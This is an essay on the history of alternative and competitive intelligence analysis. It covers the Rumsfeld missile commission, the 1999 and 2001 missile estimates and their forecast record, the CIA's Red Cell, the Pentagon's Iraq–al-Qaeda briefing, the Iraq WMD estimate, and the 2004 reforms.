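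Moynihan wrote in 1978 that in about a year the belief that the Soviet Union meant to surpass the United States had gone "from heresy to respectability". He cited Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, and Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman. Yet Brown had said he was puzzled about why the Soviet Union was pushing so hard, the question Team B claimed to have answered. To win support for an arms treaty, Aspin had argued that the United States was already behind. Politicians could share the panel's alarm about Soviet strength without accepting its explanation or its policies.

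Cahn concedes that Carter's officials paid little attention to the Team B reports, although she dates the start of the build-up to his administration. Neither she nor Prados considers an obvious alternative explanation, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The figure in the title is also too large to attribute to a panel on strategic forces. Prados puts the increase in military spending under Reagan at $1.5 trillion. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put the combined cost of the strategic modernisation programmes of Carter, Reagan and Bush at $350 billion, less than a quarter of that. Team B's account of Soviet ambitions could have helped to justify the rest of the spending, as could many other things.

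The argument for the window of vulnerability depended mostly on how accurately Soviet missiles could hit American silos, which was the accuracy panel's subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had praised that panel's work, and the agencies had moved their figures towards the panel's after 1976. According to Prados, the agencies quietly halved their estimate of the most dangerous Soviet missiles' accuracy in the mid-1980s, and the window disappeared. If that means they doubled the expected miss distance, a warhead's effect on a silo falls to an eighth under the cube rule. On his account, the panel the committee praised had helped to move the estimate in the wrong direction, which supports Wallop's insistence on the accuracy of estimates.

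Eleanor Chelimsky of the GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in June 1993 that people who feared for the silos had relied on the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive power and reliability, and had ignored the submarines and bombers that would survive to retaliate. Her team also found that the Defense Department tended to overstate threats and the promise of new weapons, and to understate costs and the performance of older weapons. The department wanted new weapons, so it had reason to exaggerate even without Team B. William Perry, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, replied that the projections of the early 1980s had followed a long history of Soviet modernisation, and that nobody could have foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's changes. But Chelimsky had found that the expected growth in Soviet air defences was failing to appear well before Gorbachev took power.

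Bernard Feld, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote against the Committee on the Present Danger in the same month the Senate published its review. He did not expect the Committee to persuade the public that the Soviet Union was already stronger, because the American arsenal was demonstrably larger and less vulnerable. He found its claims about what the Soviet Union would do in the mid-1980s harder to answer, because nobody could check them yet and the Committee could always quote a blustering Russian general to support them.

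## The Rumsfeld Commission of 1998 and estimates of what could happen

In November 1995 the American intelligence agencies judged that for the next 15 years no country outside the major nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states (quoted in Cerniello, *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S*). The judgement angered Republicans in Congress, who wanted to build a national missile defence quickly, because it was the best argument for waiting.

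The Clinton administration's "3+3" policy was to develop a missile defence and decide in 2000 whether the threat justified deploying it by 2003. If it did not, the Pentagon would keep improving the design and remain able to deploy it within three years. This was safe only if the intelligence agencies could foresee a new missile more than three years ahead. The 1995 estimators expected flight tests to give at least five years' warning before a country deployed a missile, according to *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* (Spencer, 1999).

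Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attacked the assumptions behind the estimate at a hearing the committee published as *Missile Threats to the United States* (1998). By his account, the estimators had assumed that foreign help would not greatly speed up a missile programme, that export controls would keep working, and that no country with ICBMs would sell them. He thought so many errors that all made the threat look smaller must have come from political bias. But most of them could have come from one mistaken idea. The estimators seem to have expected new missile powers to develop missiles much as the United States and the Soviet Union had, slowly and with long series of tests.

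Robert Gates, a former CIA director, chaired an independent review ordered by Congress. His panel criticised parts of the estimate but found no politicisation, and agreed that hostile countries without ICBMs were unlikely to have any able to reach the United States before 2010. Joseph Cirincione, who directed non-proliferation work at the Carnegie Endowment, described what followed at a hearing published as the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Ballistic Missile Threats to the United States* (2000). He said Gates testified in December 1996 that the case for the estimate was even stronger than the agencies had presented in public. According to Cirincione, some members of Congress disliked this answer and convened another panel, which gave them the answer they wanted.

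The dates complicate his story. The law that ordered the Gates review also created the second panel, so Congress had asked for the panel before hearing Gates's answer. But the panel did not start work until January 1998, when everyone involved had known that answer for a year.

### The nine commissioners

The second panel was the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, led by Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Secretary of Defense at the time of Team B. Congressional leaders of both parties nominated its nine members, and the Director of Central Intelligence appointed them. Republicans picked six of the nine, according to *Rumsfeld Reprise* (Thielmann 2003), a critical article in the Arms Control Association's journal.

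Even so, the Commission was more mixed than Team B, whose organisers had picked only people with sombre views. Paul Wolfowitz had been a Team B adviser, and William Graham and William Schneider had served in the Reagan administration. James Woolsey had been President Clinton's CIA director, and General Larry Welch had been chief of staff of the Air Force. Three others were known to have doubts about missile defence, as Schneider later told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee. They were the physicist Richard Garwin, the arms control expert Barry Blechman, and General Lee Butler, who had commanded the American nuclear forces and now wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

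Over six months the commissioners received some 200 briefings from more than 300 people. In March 1999 the commission released an unclassified version of a "side letter" on the agencies' own work, which accompanied its report (Rumsfeld Commission, 1999). After one two-hour briefing, a manager waited for the briefers to leave and told the commissioners that most of what they had just heard was wrong. The briefers had not known this because they lacked access to some of the most secret information. Another time the commissioners gathered a dozen or more analysts to compare several countries' missiles, and found that few had the same information as the commissioners. Secrecy rules had created something like the hidden profiles that psychologists set up in experiments, and the outsiders were better placed than the insiders to put the evidence together.

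The commissioners agreed unanimously on their findings. Rumsfeld (1999) explained in *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat* that he had wanted this because the full report ran to more than 300 secret pages and the public could read only a summary of about 36. He thought people could easily dismiss a divided report if they could not examine the arguments on each side. He added that the members had not reached agreement by "diving for the middle".

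Calvert's reasoning about critics implies that the agreement of Garwin, Butler and Blechman was more informative than Rumsfeld's, because nobody would have expected missile-defence sceptics to find a larger threat. But the commissioners had no mandate to recommend a response, and their main finding was about what a country could do after it had decided to build a missile. Someone who thought such a decision unlikely could have signed that finding without changing his mind.

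### What a determined country could do

The Rumsfeld Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) starts from the claim that the American and Soviet experience had become a poor guide to new missile programs. A country that wanted to threaten a city needed only a few missiles, which did not have to be accurate or very safe. It could buy technology and expertise from Russia, China or another new missile power. It would also hide its work, with some knowledge of how American intelligence would look for it.

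North Korea's No Dong missile, which could fly about 1,300 kilometres, was the main example. American analysts expected any country to run a series of tests before deploying a missile, but North Korea deployed the No Dong after apparently testing it only once, in 1993. The commissioners believed that it did so long before the American government noticed. Pakistan's medium-range Ghauri, which flew in April 1998, was a version of the same missile, so analysts could not have predicted it by studying the history of Pakistani engineering.

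The commissioners asked what a country still had to do before its first long-range flight and how many ways it could do it, whereas analysts usually project forward from the known state of a programme. They paid attention to inputs, such as foreign engineers, imported parts and the urgency with which a country built underground facilities. These can appear years before the outputs that analysts normally count, such as test flights and finished missiles. The commissioners compared programmes in North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan, and took advice from engineers at companies that build rockets.

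This required analysts to go beyond what the evidence firmly established. The commissioners defended this approach by pointing out that when estimators had kept to what they knew, their assessments had lagged behind the real programmes by two to eight years and had missed some programmes altogether.

In the side letter, the Rumsfeld Commission recommended that analysts write down rival explanations of a programme and then ask for intelligence that could disprove one of them. The commissioners distinguished an absence of evidence from specific evidence of absence. Team B had treated the failure to find a Soviet anti-submarine system as a reason for suspicion. Under the commission's procedure, someone would have had to specify what traces such a system would leave and send a ship or satellite to look for them.

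One of the three questions that guided the Commission's work was whether a power "intent on" threatening the United States could obtain the technology and shorten the time between American discovery of the threat and the missile's arrival. The disputes over Soviet forces had shown how much of a forecast depends on intentions, but the commissioners took the country's intention for granted in this question. They therefore had to judge only its capabilities, and could give a fairly confident answer.

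The commissioners concluded that North Korea and Iran would each be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know of such a decision for several of those years. Under some scenarios it might have "little or no warning" before a missile became operational. Most of those scenarios involved shortcuts, in which a country bought complete missiles, tested them abroad, stationed them in a friendly country closer to America, or fired shorter-range ones from a ship. China had already sold Saudi Arabia complete missiles with a range of 3,100 kilometres.

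Blechman later explained that the five years ran from a decision, not from the report's release. But the commissioners had also written that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were "even now pursuing" missiles to do it, so readers could reasonably infer that the five years had already begun.

### The launch of August 1998

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded. Their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote on 24 August 1998 that they remained confident of getting the necessary warning of a home-grown ICBM programme. They thought it unlikely that a hostile state would acquire an ICBM quickly through foreign help and a high-risk programme without the agencies noticing. Rumsfeld replied a month later that home-grown programmes did not exist, because every country got help from somebody, and that the developments Shelton called unlikely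 had all happened already. *Missile Controversies* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999) prints both letters.

On 31 August, a week after Shelton's letter, North Korea fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan. American intelligence had expected the launch, but not a third stage or a satellite. Rumsfeld told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the commissioners had not expected them either. The third stage failed and the satellite did not reach orbit. But on the rocket's first flight, North Korea had separated two stages, which many experts had thought too difficult for it to manage soon.

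The launch was good evidence for the Commission's claims about surprise and skipped tests, but weaker evidence about ICBMs. Robert Walpole, the National Intelligence Officer responsible for the agencies' missile estimates, later said that the rocket could have carried a small payload to the United States, meaning a biological or chemical weapon rather than a nuclear one. Thielmann notes that North Korea would also have needed a warhead that could survive re-entry and a way of steering it to a target. He reports that critics called this imaginary weapon the "golf ball of death".

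At the October hearing, Rumsfeld also cut the forecast for Iraq from ten years to five. He said that the original figure had assumed that UN sanctions and inspections would continue, and that this now looked unlikely. But in the July summary, the commissioners had said that an Iraqi effort after the UN lifted its controls would take up to ten years. On that wording, the ten years would have begun when inspections ended, so the end of inspections was not a reason to shorten the forecast.

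### The 1999 estimate and its new yardsticks

George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had at first defended the agencies' longer timeline. In January 1999 his staff told the commissioners that they would involve former commissioners in the next estimate, consult more outside experts, and expand competitive analysis and "red teaming", in which analysts play the adversary. Walpole had former commissioners read drafts. He also asked missile contractors to design the rockets that the countries in question could build soonest, so that his analysts would not rely on how the Russians or Americans had built theirs.

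The resulting estimate, summarised in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), used different measures from the 1995 estimate.

| | 1995 estimate | 1999 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What will countries probably do? | What could they do, and what will they probably do? |
| When a threat begins | When a country deploys the missile | When it first flies the missile successfully |
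| Area under threat | The 48 contiguous states and Canada | All 50 states |
| Period | 15 years, to 2010 | To 2015 |

Walpole explained the changes to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee in February 2000. He said a country can make threats with a missile that has flown once, even if it has never deployed it. He thought an honest analysis needed to cover both what "could" happen and what was "likely" to, because the earlier estimates had covered only what was likely and the Rumsfeld Commission only what was possible.

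Cirincione told the same hearing that counting from the first test instead of deployment made the threat about five years earlier. Adding Alaska and Hawaii moved the target about 5,000 kilometres closer, the distance from Seattle to the end of the Aleutian Islands. Walpole had foreseen this objection. The secret version of the estimate listed cities that each missile could reach, including Atlanta, Miami and Bangor, Maine, so the estimators were not counting a missile as a threat merely because it could hit an island near Russia.

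The new measures made it hard to tell how much the threat had grown. Senator Fred Thompson observed that every assessment since 1995 seemed to bring the danger closer. Senator Thad Cochran asked what had changed so dramatically in four years. The 1995 estimators had thought Iran could not develop an ICBM before 2010, and their successors said it could test one in the next few years. Walpole answered that the two statements were about different things. The 1995 judgement, he said, was much closer to what the 1999 estimators thought likely. He added that part of the remaining difference was real, because nobody in 1995 had thought of Iran copying the Taepo Dong-1.

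Not all the analysts liked the change. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ballistic Missile Threat Evolves* (1999), which Cirincione wrote the day after the release, quotes a caveat from the estimate. Some analysts, whose agencies the caveat does not name, believed that giving prominence to what countries "could" develop lent too much credence to developments "that may prove implausible". Thielmann, who had run the missile proliferation office in the State Department's intelligence bureau, writes that his bureau was the only one to dissent in public. In February 2001 the bureau's acting head testified that, of the countries seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten the American homeland in that decade, and only if it ended its moratorium on test flights. The estimators kept both yardsticks in their next estimate, in December 2001.

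### What a "could" statement leaves out

Suppose analysts think there is a 40 per cent chance that a government will decide to build an ICBM, and a 25 per cent chance that it will succeed within five years if it decides to. The chance of both is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. Out of 100 such countries, 60 would never decide to build the missile, 30 would decide to but fail to finish it in time, and 10 would succeed.

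Suppose analysts put the chance that a country decides to build an ICBM at 40 per cent, and the chance that it then succeeds within five years at 25 per cent. The country could have an ICBM within five years of a decision, but the likelihood that it will decide and succeed is 10 per cent. If the chance of a decision were 4 per cent, the likelihood would be 1 per cent and the "could" statement would be just as true. Even if the engineers were certain to succeed, the likelihood would be only 40 per cent, because the country might not decide to build the missile. The Commission's technical work could therefore have been perfect without showing Congress how probable a missile was, let alone an attack.

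A statement about what a country could do is hard to check afterwards. If the country tests an ICBM, the statement was true. If it does not, the statement may still have been true, because the government may never have decided to build one, or may have decided to and had bad luck. To prove the statement false, analysts would have to show that the country lacked the ability all along, which usually takes access to its factories and archives.

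The Commission's wording, "within about five years of a decision", sets a time limit that a bare "could" lacks, but it can be tested only if the date of the decision is known. The commissioners themselves said that the United States might not learn that date for several years. Rumsfeld told senators in September 1998 that North Korea might have decided four years earlier. If so, the estimate implied that it could have an ICBM by about 1999. If it had not yet decided, the five-year period had not begun.

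The Brier score, a common way to score a probability forecast, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who said 10 per cent scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Over many forecasts, the forecaster with the lowest average score has done best.

We can treat at least one judgement in the 1999 estimate this way, because the analysts disagreed about when Iran would test an ICBM that could reach the United States. Walpole explained each group's reasoning to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee and said that all three positions were defensible. The table adds a purely illustrative percentage for each phrase, and the penalty the group would have received when 2015 ended without a test.

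| Reasoning | Test by 2015 | Percentage assumed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Iran could do, plus a few years for problems | Very likely | 90 | 0.81 |
| Rocket engineering is harder than that | Better than even | 60 | 0.36 |
| Political factors might also dissuade Iran | Less than even | 40 | 0.16 |

Walpole belonged to the group that started from what Iran could do. One outcome does not prove his method bad, since a good forecaster will sometimes be wrong when 90 per cent confident. But the group that asked whether Iran would want to go ahead did best, even though the usual argument for "could" estimates is that questions about intentions are too uncertain to answer.

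### The forecasts and the record up to 2026

| Country | Commission, 1998 | 1999 estimate: "could" | 1999 estimate: "likely" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | ICBM within about five years of a decision | Test a Taepo Dong-2 at any time | A threat by 2015, "most likely" | Taepo Dong-2 failed in 2006; satellite in orbit in 2012; first ICBM test in July 2017 |
| Iran | Within about five years of a decision | Test an ICBM by 2005 | A threat by 2015, "probably" | Small satellite in orbit in 2009; no publicly known ICBM test |
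| Iraq | Within ten years, revised to five | Test an ICBM by 2005 | A threat by 2015, "possibly"; most analysts thought a test unlikely | American-led invasion in 2003; no ICBM test |

The 1995 estimate was right on the question it addressed. When its 15-year forecast period ended in November 2010, no hostile country had newly acquired a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states. North Korea came closest, but its long-range rockets had failed in 2006 and 2009. It flew its first ICBM, the Hwasong-14, almost seven years after the forecast period ended.

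The 1995 estimators' forecast was better than their reasons for it. Walpole admitted in 2000 that they had expected international export controls to stop more technology than they did. Many outside experts traced the engine of North Korea's 2017 missiles to a Soviet design, which suggests that foreign help mattered as much as the Commission had thought. North Korea also flew only three ICBMs, between July and November 2017, before declaring its nuclear force complete, so anyone who had counted on five years of warning from flight tests would have had about five months. The Commission had predicted more accurately than the 1995 estimators how a new missile power would emerge, although the missile did not come from the Scud technology on which the commissioners had based their five-year estimate.

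The commissioners did worse on timing, as far as anyone can tell. Thielmann pointed out on the report's fifth anniversary that no new missile power had flown anything with even half the range of an ICBM. If North Korea had decided to build an ICBM by 1998, as the commissioners implied, it took 19 years rather than five. Their defenders can answer that North Korea suspended long-range tests from 1999 and may not have made the decision until much later. If it decided in 2012, the Commission was exactly right. The forecast could be right or 14 years off, depending on a date nobody knows, so it was of little use to anyone planning a budget in 1998.

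The forecast for Iran has failed if the government decided in the 1990s to build an ICBM, and is untested if it never did. Walpole told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that he thought Iran had already decided, but that the agencies did not agree. The 1999 analysts did agree that by 2010 Iran would probably test a space rocket that it could convert into an ICBM carrying several hundred kilograms. Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009, but with a rocket far too small for such a payload.

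The forecast for Iraq could not be tested, because the invasion removed the government it was about. The invasion followed from another set of estimates of Iraqi weapons, which were wrong.

Whether a forecast came true can depend on the standard the estimators used. North Korea had not deployed an ICBM by the end of 2015, so the forecast that it would "most likely" be a threat by then failed by the 1995 standard. By the 1999 standard, the forecast arguably came true in December 2012, when North Korea put a satellite into orbit with a rocket it might have converted into a missile. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (December 2001) said that the Taepo Dong-2 "may be ready for flight-testing". The missile first flew more than four years later and failed within a minute, but neither fact contradicts "may be".

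### Critics and defenders

Cirincione considered the "could" standard the deepest flaw in the 1999 estimate. He told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that it made the report "very mushy", because almost everything could happen in ten years and a reader could not easily find what the analysts believed would happen. He also objected that the forecasts did not allow for major political change, and so overstated the threat from three small countries and understated what Russia and China might do if relations with them collapsed.

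His complaint that the estimators had obscured the likelihoods was only partly fair, since they had printed them in italics. Walpole told the senators that the day after the release, a newspaper quoted someone from the Carnegie Endowment, whom he did not name, as saying that the estimate gave no likelihoods. Walpole telephoned him, and he admitted that he had not read it yet. But the mistake also lends the complaint some support, because it suggests that people hear about the "could" half of a "could and likely" estimate first.

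Much of what the estimators thought likely received little attention. They judged that a nuclear, chemical or biological attack on American territory was more likely to come by ship, truck or aircraft than by missile. Senator Carl Levin spent much of his time at the hearing reading this judgment back to Walpole. The estimators also expected the number of Russian warheads to fall by thousands, which would shrink the total missile threat to the United States. Thielmann complained that readers had to infer this from the summary.

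Thielmann thought that the Commission had not only made a bad forecast but also helped to kill the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and diverted money from better uses. President Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, with Rumsfeld as his Secretary of Defense. Later academic critics made a similar case against the 1999 estimate, arguing that exaggerated fear of surprise led the United States to rush its testing and deploy a costly and less effective defence too early. Both arguments depend on the documents having had a good deal of influence, but the Republican leadership had wanted a missile defence before either document existed, and might have built one without them.

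Schneider confirmed to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that the commissioners had made no recommendation about missile defence. Levin then read out a Washington Post editorial that said they had urged its deployment. The editorial writer had added a policy recommendation to a finding about what was possible, and nothing said at the hearing suggested that this mistake was unusual.

Other critics thought the 1999 estimators had not gone far enough. Spencer wanted them to consider that North Korea might test or station missiles in another country. William Graham, the former commissioner, told a House committee that the estimators had put too much weight on intentions.

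Cirincione did not adequately answer both men's point that a government planning defences needs to know what might happen as well as what probably will. The best forecast in 1995 was that no hostile country would have an ICBM by 2010, but a president also needed to know how bad an error could be and how late he would learn of it. Tenet made this point in his reply to the Commission, writing that the agencies had to keep challenging their assumptions where evidence was limited and the stakes were high.

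The strongest part of the Commission's case concerned warning time. If a defence takes three years to build, the government can wait at little risk when the agencies can promise five years' warning, however frightening the threat, but with only one year's warning it has to decide before it knows whether the threat will appear. The Commission's argument was therefore useful for the "3+3" policy, and the events of 2017 suggest that the commissioners were right to doubt the promise of five years' warning.

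But warning time alone is not enough to decide whether to buy a defence. Suppose a defence costs 5 units of money and would work perfectly, preventing a loss of 100. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, the expected loss without it is 10, and the defence is worth buying. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 2, and the money is better spent elsewhere. An attack "could" happen in both cases, so a planner who is told only that has to supply the probability himself, and is likely to take it from his own opinions about missile defence.

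Walpole therefore improved on the estimate of 1995 and on the Commission's report by printing both kinds of statement. His estimate also allows a comparison that earlier disputes do not. People could blame Team B's conclusions on its one-sided membership. The Commission had members from both parties, including opponents of missile defence, but its report was nearly as controversial. The Commission differed from the Gates panel in both its members and its question, so comparing the two doesn't show which mattered more.

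In 1999, however, the same analysts used the same evidence to estimate both what Iraq could do and what it was likely to do. They said that Iraq could test an ICBM by 2005, but most of them thought it was unlikely to test one before 2015. Since the same people made both estimates, membership cannot explain the difference. Even a panel made up entirely of arms controllers would probably have agreed that a determined government could buy the parts for an ICBM and hide the work.

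## Red cells and required alternative analysis after 2001

Within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the CIA's senior analysts to set up a group that would disagree with everyone else in the building. He called it the Red Cell because he thought the name sounded conspiratorial. Unlike Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission, it had no closing date. Peter Clement, a former manager of CIA analysts, wrote in *Impact of Intelligence Integration on CIA Analysis* (2021) that it was still running twenty years later.

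### The Red Cell

Tenet kept terrorism experts out of the CIA's Red Cell, although terrorism was its first subject. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book about such teams, said at the book's launch that none of the first six or seven members was a terrorism expert (Council on Foreign Relations, *Red Team*). In 1974 Richard Shryock had wanted something similar, an advocate who did not share the analysts' preconceptions. Mark Henshaw, who spent three years in the unit, told WORLD (*Red Cell insider*) that it worked only on terrorism for about a year before Tenet extended its brief to everything the CIA covered.

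Ordinary CIA analysts describe what is happening in a country and estimate what will probably happen next, and they have to clear their papers with colleagues who cover the same subject. Red Cell analysts wrote memos of about three pages on what might happen, without clearing them with the experts. The CIA stamped these memos differently so that nobody would mistake them for its considered view. An account reproduced on the blog Isegoria mentions two early ones. One was about ways Osama bin Laden could damage the American economy. In the other, "The View from Usama's Cave", the analysts tried to imagine what he was thinking.

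The unit's papers are secret, but WikiLeaks published two in 2010, which the Council on Foreign Relations now gives students as models. "What If Foreigners See the United States as an 'Exporter of Terrorism'?", dated 5 February 2010, described Americans who had taken part in terrorism abroad, including a man who had scouted targets for the 2008 attack on Mumbai. It raised the question of what Washington would do if other governments demanded custody of such people on the terms Washington demanded for itself.

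The memo of 11 March 2010 was about European support for the war in Afghanistan. The Dutch government had just fallen over whether to keep its troops there. The writers thought French and German leaders had been able to ignore voters' opposition because the voters did not care very much, and that heavier casualties might change this. They also suggested messages that might win voters over, which is closer to policy advice than CIA analysts normally come. In January 2012 an Afghan soldier killed several French soldiers, and President Sarkozy brought forward the French withdrawal. The memo had identified the mechanism but gave no probability, so it hardly counts as a successful forecast.

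Red Cell analysts were not asked for a verdict. They say only that a possibility deserves some thought, whereas Pipes and his colleagues on Team B told the President's advisers that the official estimate was wrong, and readers could later check Team B's claims against the number of Backfire bombers. With no verdict to defend, Red Cell analysts have less reason to stretch the evidence, and the stamp on their papers makes it unlikely that anyone will confuse one with an estimate. The drawback is that readers lose nothing by ignoring the papers. Philip Mudd, then a senior manager in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, did not object to what the unit wrote but, as he recalled in the account on Isegoria, always asked what he was supposed to do with it. An intelligence officer had asked the same question about a devil's advocate's paper in 1974.

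Experts also resent the competition. Henshaw described an analyst with twenty years on a subject who finds that strangers, without consulting him, have presented a policymaker with a possibility he ruled out long ago. He told WORLD that the rest of an organisation will try to neuter or squash such a unit unless a senior leader protects it, and that this had happened at the CIA.

Richard Haass, who interviewed Zenko at the launch, doubted that a unit openly named the Red Cell could have much influence, because people would dismiss its members as gadflies. Zenko agreed that readers had grown used to it. This is a milder form of Calvert's problem of the habitual critic, since the Red Cell does not always lean the same way. The CIA has tried to keep its readers by timing the papers to the President's diplomatic schedule. Nobody outside the agency can tell how often a paper changed a decision,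 or how many of the imagined dangers happened.

### The Pentagon's briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda

Pentagon officials began a more ambitious kind of alternative analysis that same autumn. Douglas Feith, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had a two-man unit that went through raw intelligence, meaning agents' reports and intercepted messages that no analyst had yet assessed. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon identify the men as David Wurmser and Michael Maloof, and write that people who saw their briefing described an attempt to show numerous connections.

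The briefing that caused most of the trouble began in July 2002, when Paul Wolfowitz, by then Rumsfeld's deputy, told his special assistant and two members of Feith's staff to take a fresh look at the agencies' reporting on contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith's former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, gave this account in its *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) and insisted that the two-man unit had not done the work. Wolfowitz had advised Team B and sat on the Rumsfeld Commission, so this was the third time he had been involved in reassessing the agencies' view of a threat.

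Wolfowitz's staff asked how the contacts would look without the assumption that secular Iraqi Baathists and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. The Israeli failure of 1973 had shown that this was a sensible question. But dropping that assumption only allows that they might have cooperated. The staff went further and described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" with cooperation in every category. They also listed as "known" a meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that the contacts had ever grown into a working relationship, and did not believe that the Prague meeting had taken place.

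The staff presented versions of the briefing to Rumsfeld, to Tenet, and in September to the Deputy National Security Advisor and the Vice President's chief of staff. At the White House they showed a slide saying there were "fundamental problems" with how the agencies assessed the information. The agencies had no notice of that meeting and no chance to comment.

The DoD Inspector General's *Text Version of DoD IG Report on the Office of Special Plans* (2007) is based on a year's investigation and 75 interviews. The inspector general concluded that the work of Feith's policy office was legal and authorised but "inappropriate". The office had produced alternative intelligence assessments without clearly showing how they differed from the agencies' consensus, and had in some cases presented them as intelligence. The underlying reports did not fully support its conclusions. Gary Thomas of Voice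 of America wrote that the inspector general also thought the office was predisposed to prove a link.

The policy office replied that every version was marked as a draft, and that the officials who saw it already had the agencies' reports and could hardly have missed the difference. Tenet had told Congress that there was solid reporting of senior contacts going back a decade. The office also cited the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had agreed unanimously in 2004 that the staff's work had not changed any of the agencies' judgements. It argued that if officials could not ask their own staff to criticise intelligence, nobody would challenge the next mistake.

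The office was right that an official may ask for such criticism, and the inspector general had not found otherwise. But the fact that the agencies held to their judgements does not help the office much, because any effect the briefing had was on the officials who saw it. The Pentagon staff told the White House that the agencies were reasoning badly, and nobody in the room could answer for the agencies. The rules of 1976 had at least put Team B's report and the agencies' reply in the same volume, and the Red Cell's papers carried a stamp identifying them as its work.

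### The estimate of Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They wrote it in about three weeks, at the request of senators who were about to vote on the war. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

Several agencies dissented from parts of the estimate, but none dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a full nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's experts on uranium centrifuges, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for rockets, though it accepted on other grounds that the nuclear programme was under way. The Air Force doubted that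 Iraq's small drones were meant to spread germs.

President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the failure. In its *Report to the President* (2005), the commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. Analysts had begun by assuming that Iraq had kept its weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors in the 1990s, and after the 1991 war the inspectors had found a nuclear programme much more advanced than the agencies had believed. The commissioners did not consider the assumption unreasonable, but they objected that analysts had come to demand proof that the weapons did not exist, had read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and had not told policymakers how much of the estimate rested on inference.

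Analysts thus attributed the lack of evidence to Iraqi concealment, much as Team B had done with the missing anti-submarine system. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the war began four months later. The agencies did not change their main judgements.

Dividing the work among specialists helped to protect the assumption that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Davis, in the essay reprinted by Bruce, mentions a CIA weapons analyst who admitted taking this as "given". He examined the evidence on each weapon critically, but he expected to find a case for it. A senior reader who saw several specialists report probable weapons would have thought that each had confirmed the assumption independently, when they had all started from it. Davis adds that Saddam was deliberately vague because he was more afraid of Iran learning that he had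 no weapons than of the Americans believing that he had them. An analyst told to explain the evidence as if Iraq had no such weapons might have thought of this.

Nobody seems to have given that order forcefully. The Silberman–Robb commission found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change a judgement, but it thought they had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism. Davis says the drafters knew that Bush wanted the threat emphasised. In the same months Wolfowitz had his staff attack the agencies' more cautious judgement about al-Qaeda, while nobody was assigned to challenge their more alarming judgement about weapons. This choice was as one-sided as the choice of panels in 1976. Officials who can choose which judgements to have challenged will tend to choose the ones that hinder their plans.

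### The 2004 law and the Tradecraft Primer

Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which also created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The Director had to set up a process to ensure that the agencies conducted alternative analysis (also called "red-team analysis" in the law) of the information and conclusions in their products, and had to put a person or office in charge of it. The law also required regular reviews of whether finished papers separated evidence from assumptions, and gave analysts an official to approach if they thought somebody was politicising their work.

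The 2004 law requires alternative analysis "as appropriate", but Congress did not say who should judge that. General Wilson's 1975 compromise had at least listed the cases that called for an advocate. The 2004 wording would have let the agencies challenge a dozen less important papers and leave the Iraqi weapons estimate unchallenged.

The CIA was already changing its own practice. According to Clement, about ten full-time and ten part-time officers reviewed all the intelligence on Iraqi weapons since the mid-1980s and built a timeline of when the analysis had changed. The agency then gave every analyst a two-day course on structured techniques and published a handbook of them. The March 2009 version, *A Tradecraft Primer*, describes twelve techniques.

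| Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Make assumptions and evidence visible | Key assumptions check; quality of information check; indicators of change; analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) |
| Challenge a prevailing view | Devil's advocacy; Team A/Team B; high-impact/low-probability analysis; "what if?" analysis |
| Find possibilities nobody has considered | Brainstorming; outside-in thinking; red team analysis; alternative futures |

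A key assumptions check is the simplest of these techniques. Analysts write down every premise of their judgement, including those that seem too obvious to mention, and ask why each must be true and what would show that it is false. In a "what if?" analysis, they suppose that an unlikely event has happened and work backwards to explain how it could have come about.

The Primer's Team A/Team B technique differs from the 1976 exercise it is named after. The Primer recommends it when analysts already hold two strong, competing views. Each side makes its best case, and a jury of colleagues questions both. In 1976 only the B Team was arguing a case. Anyone following the Primer would have had to find a second group of advocates or admit that there was only one view to argue.

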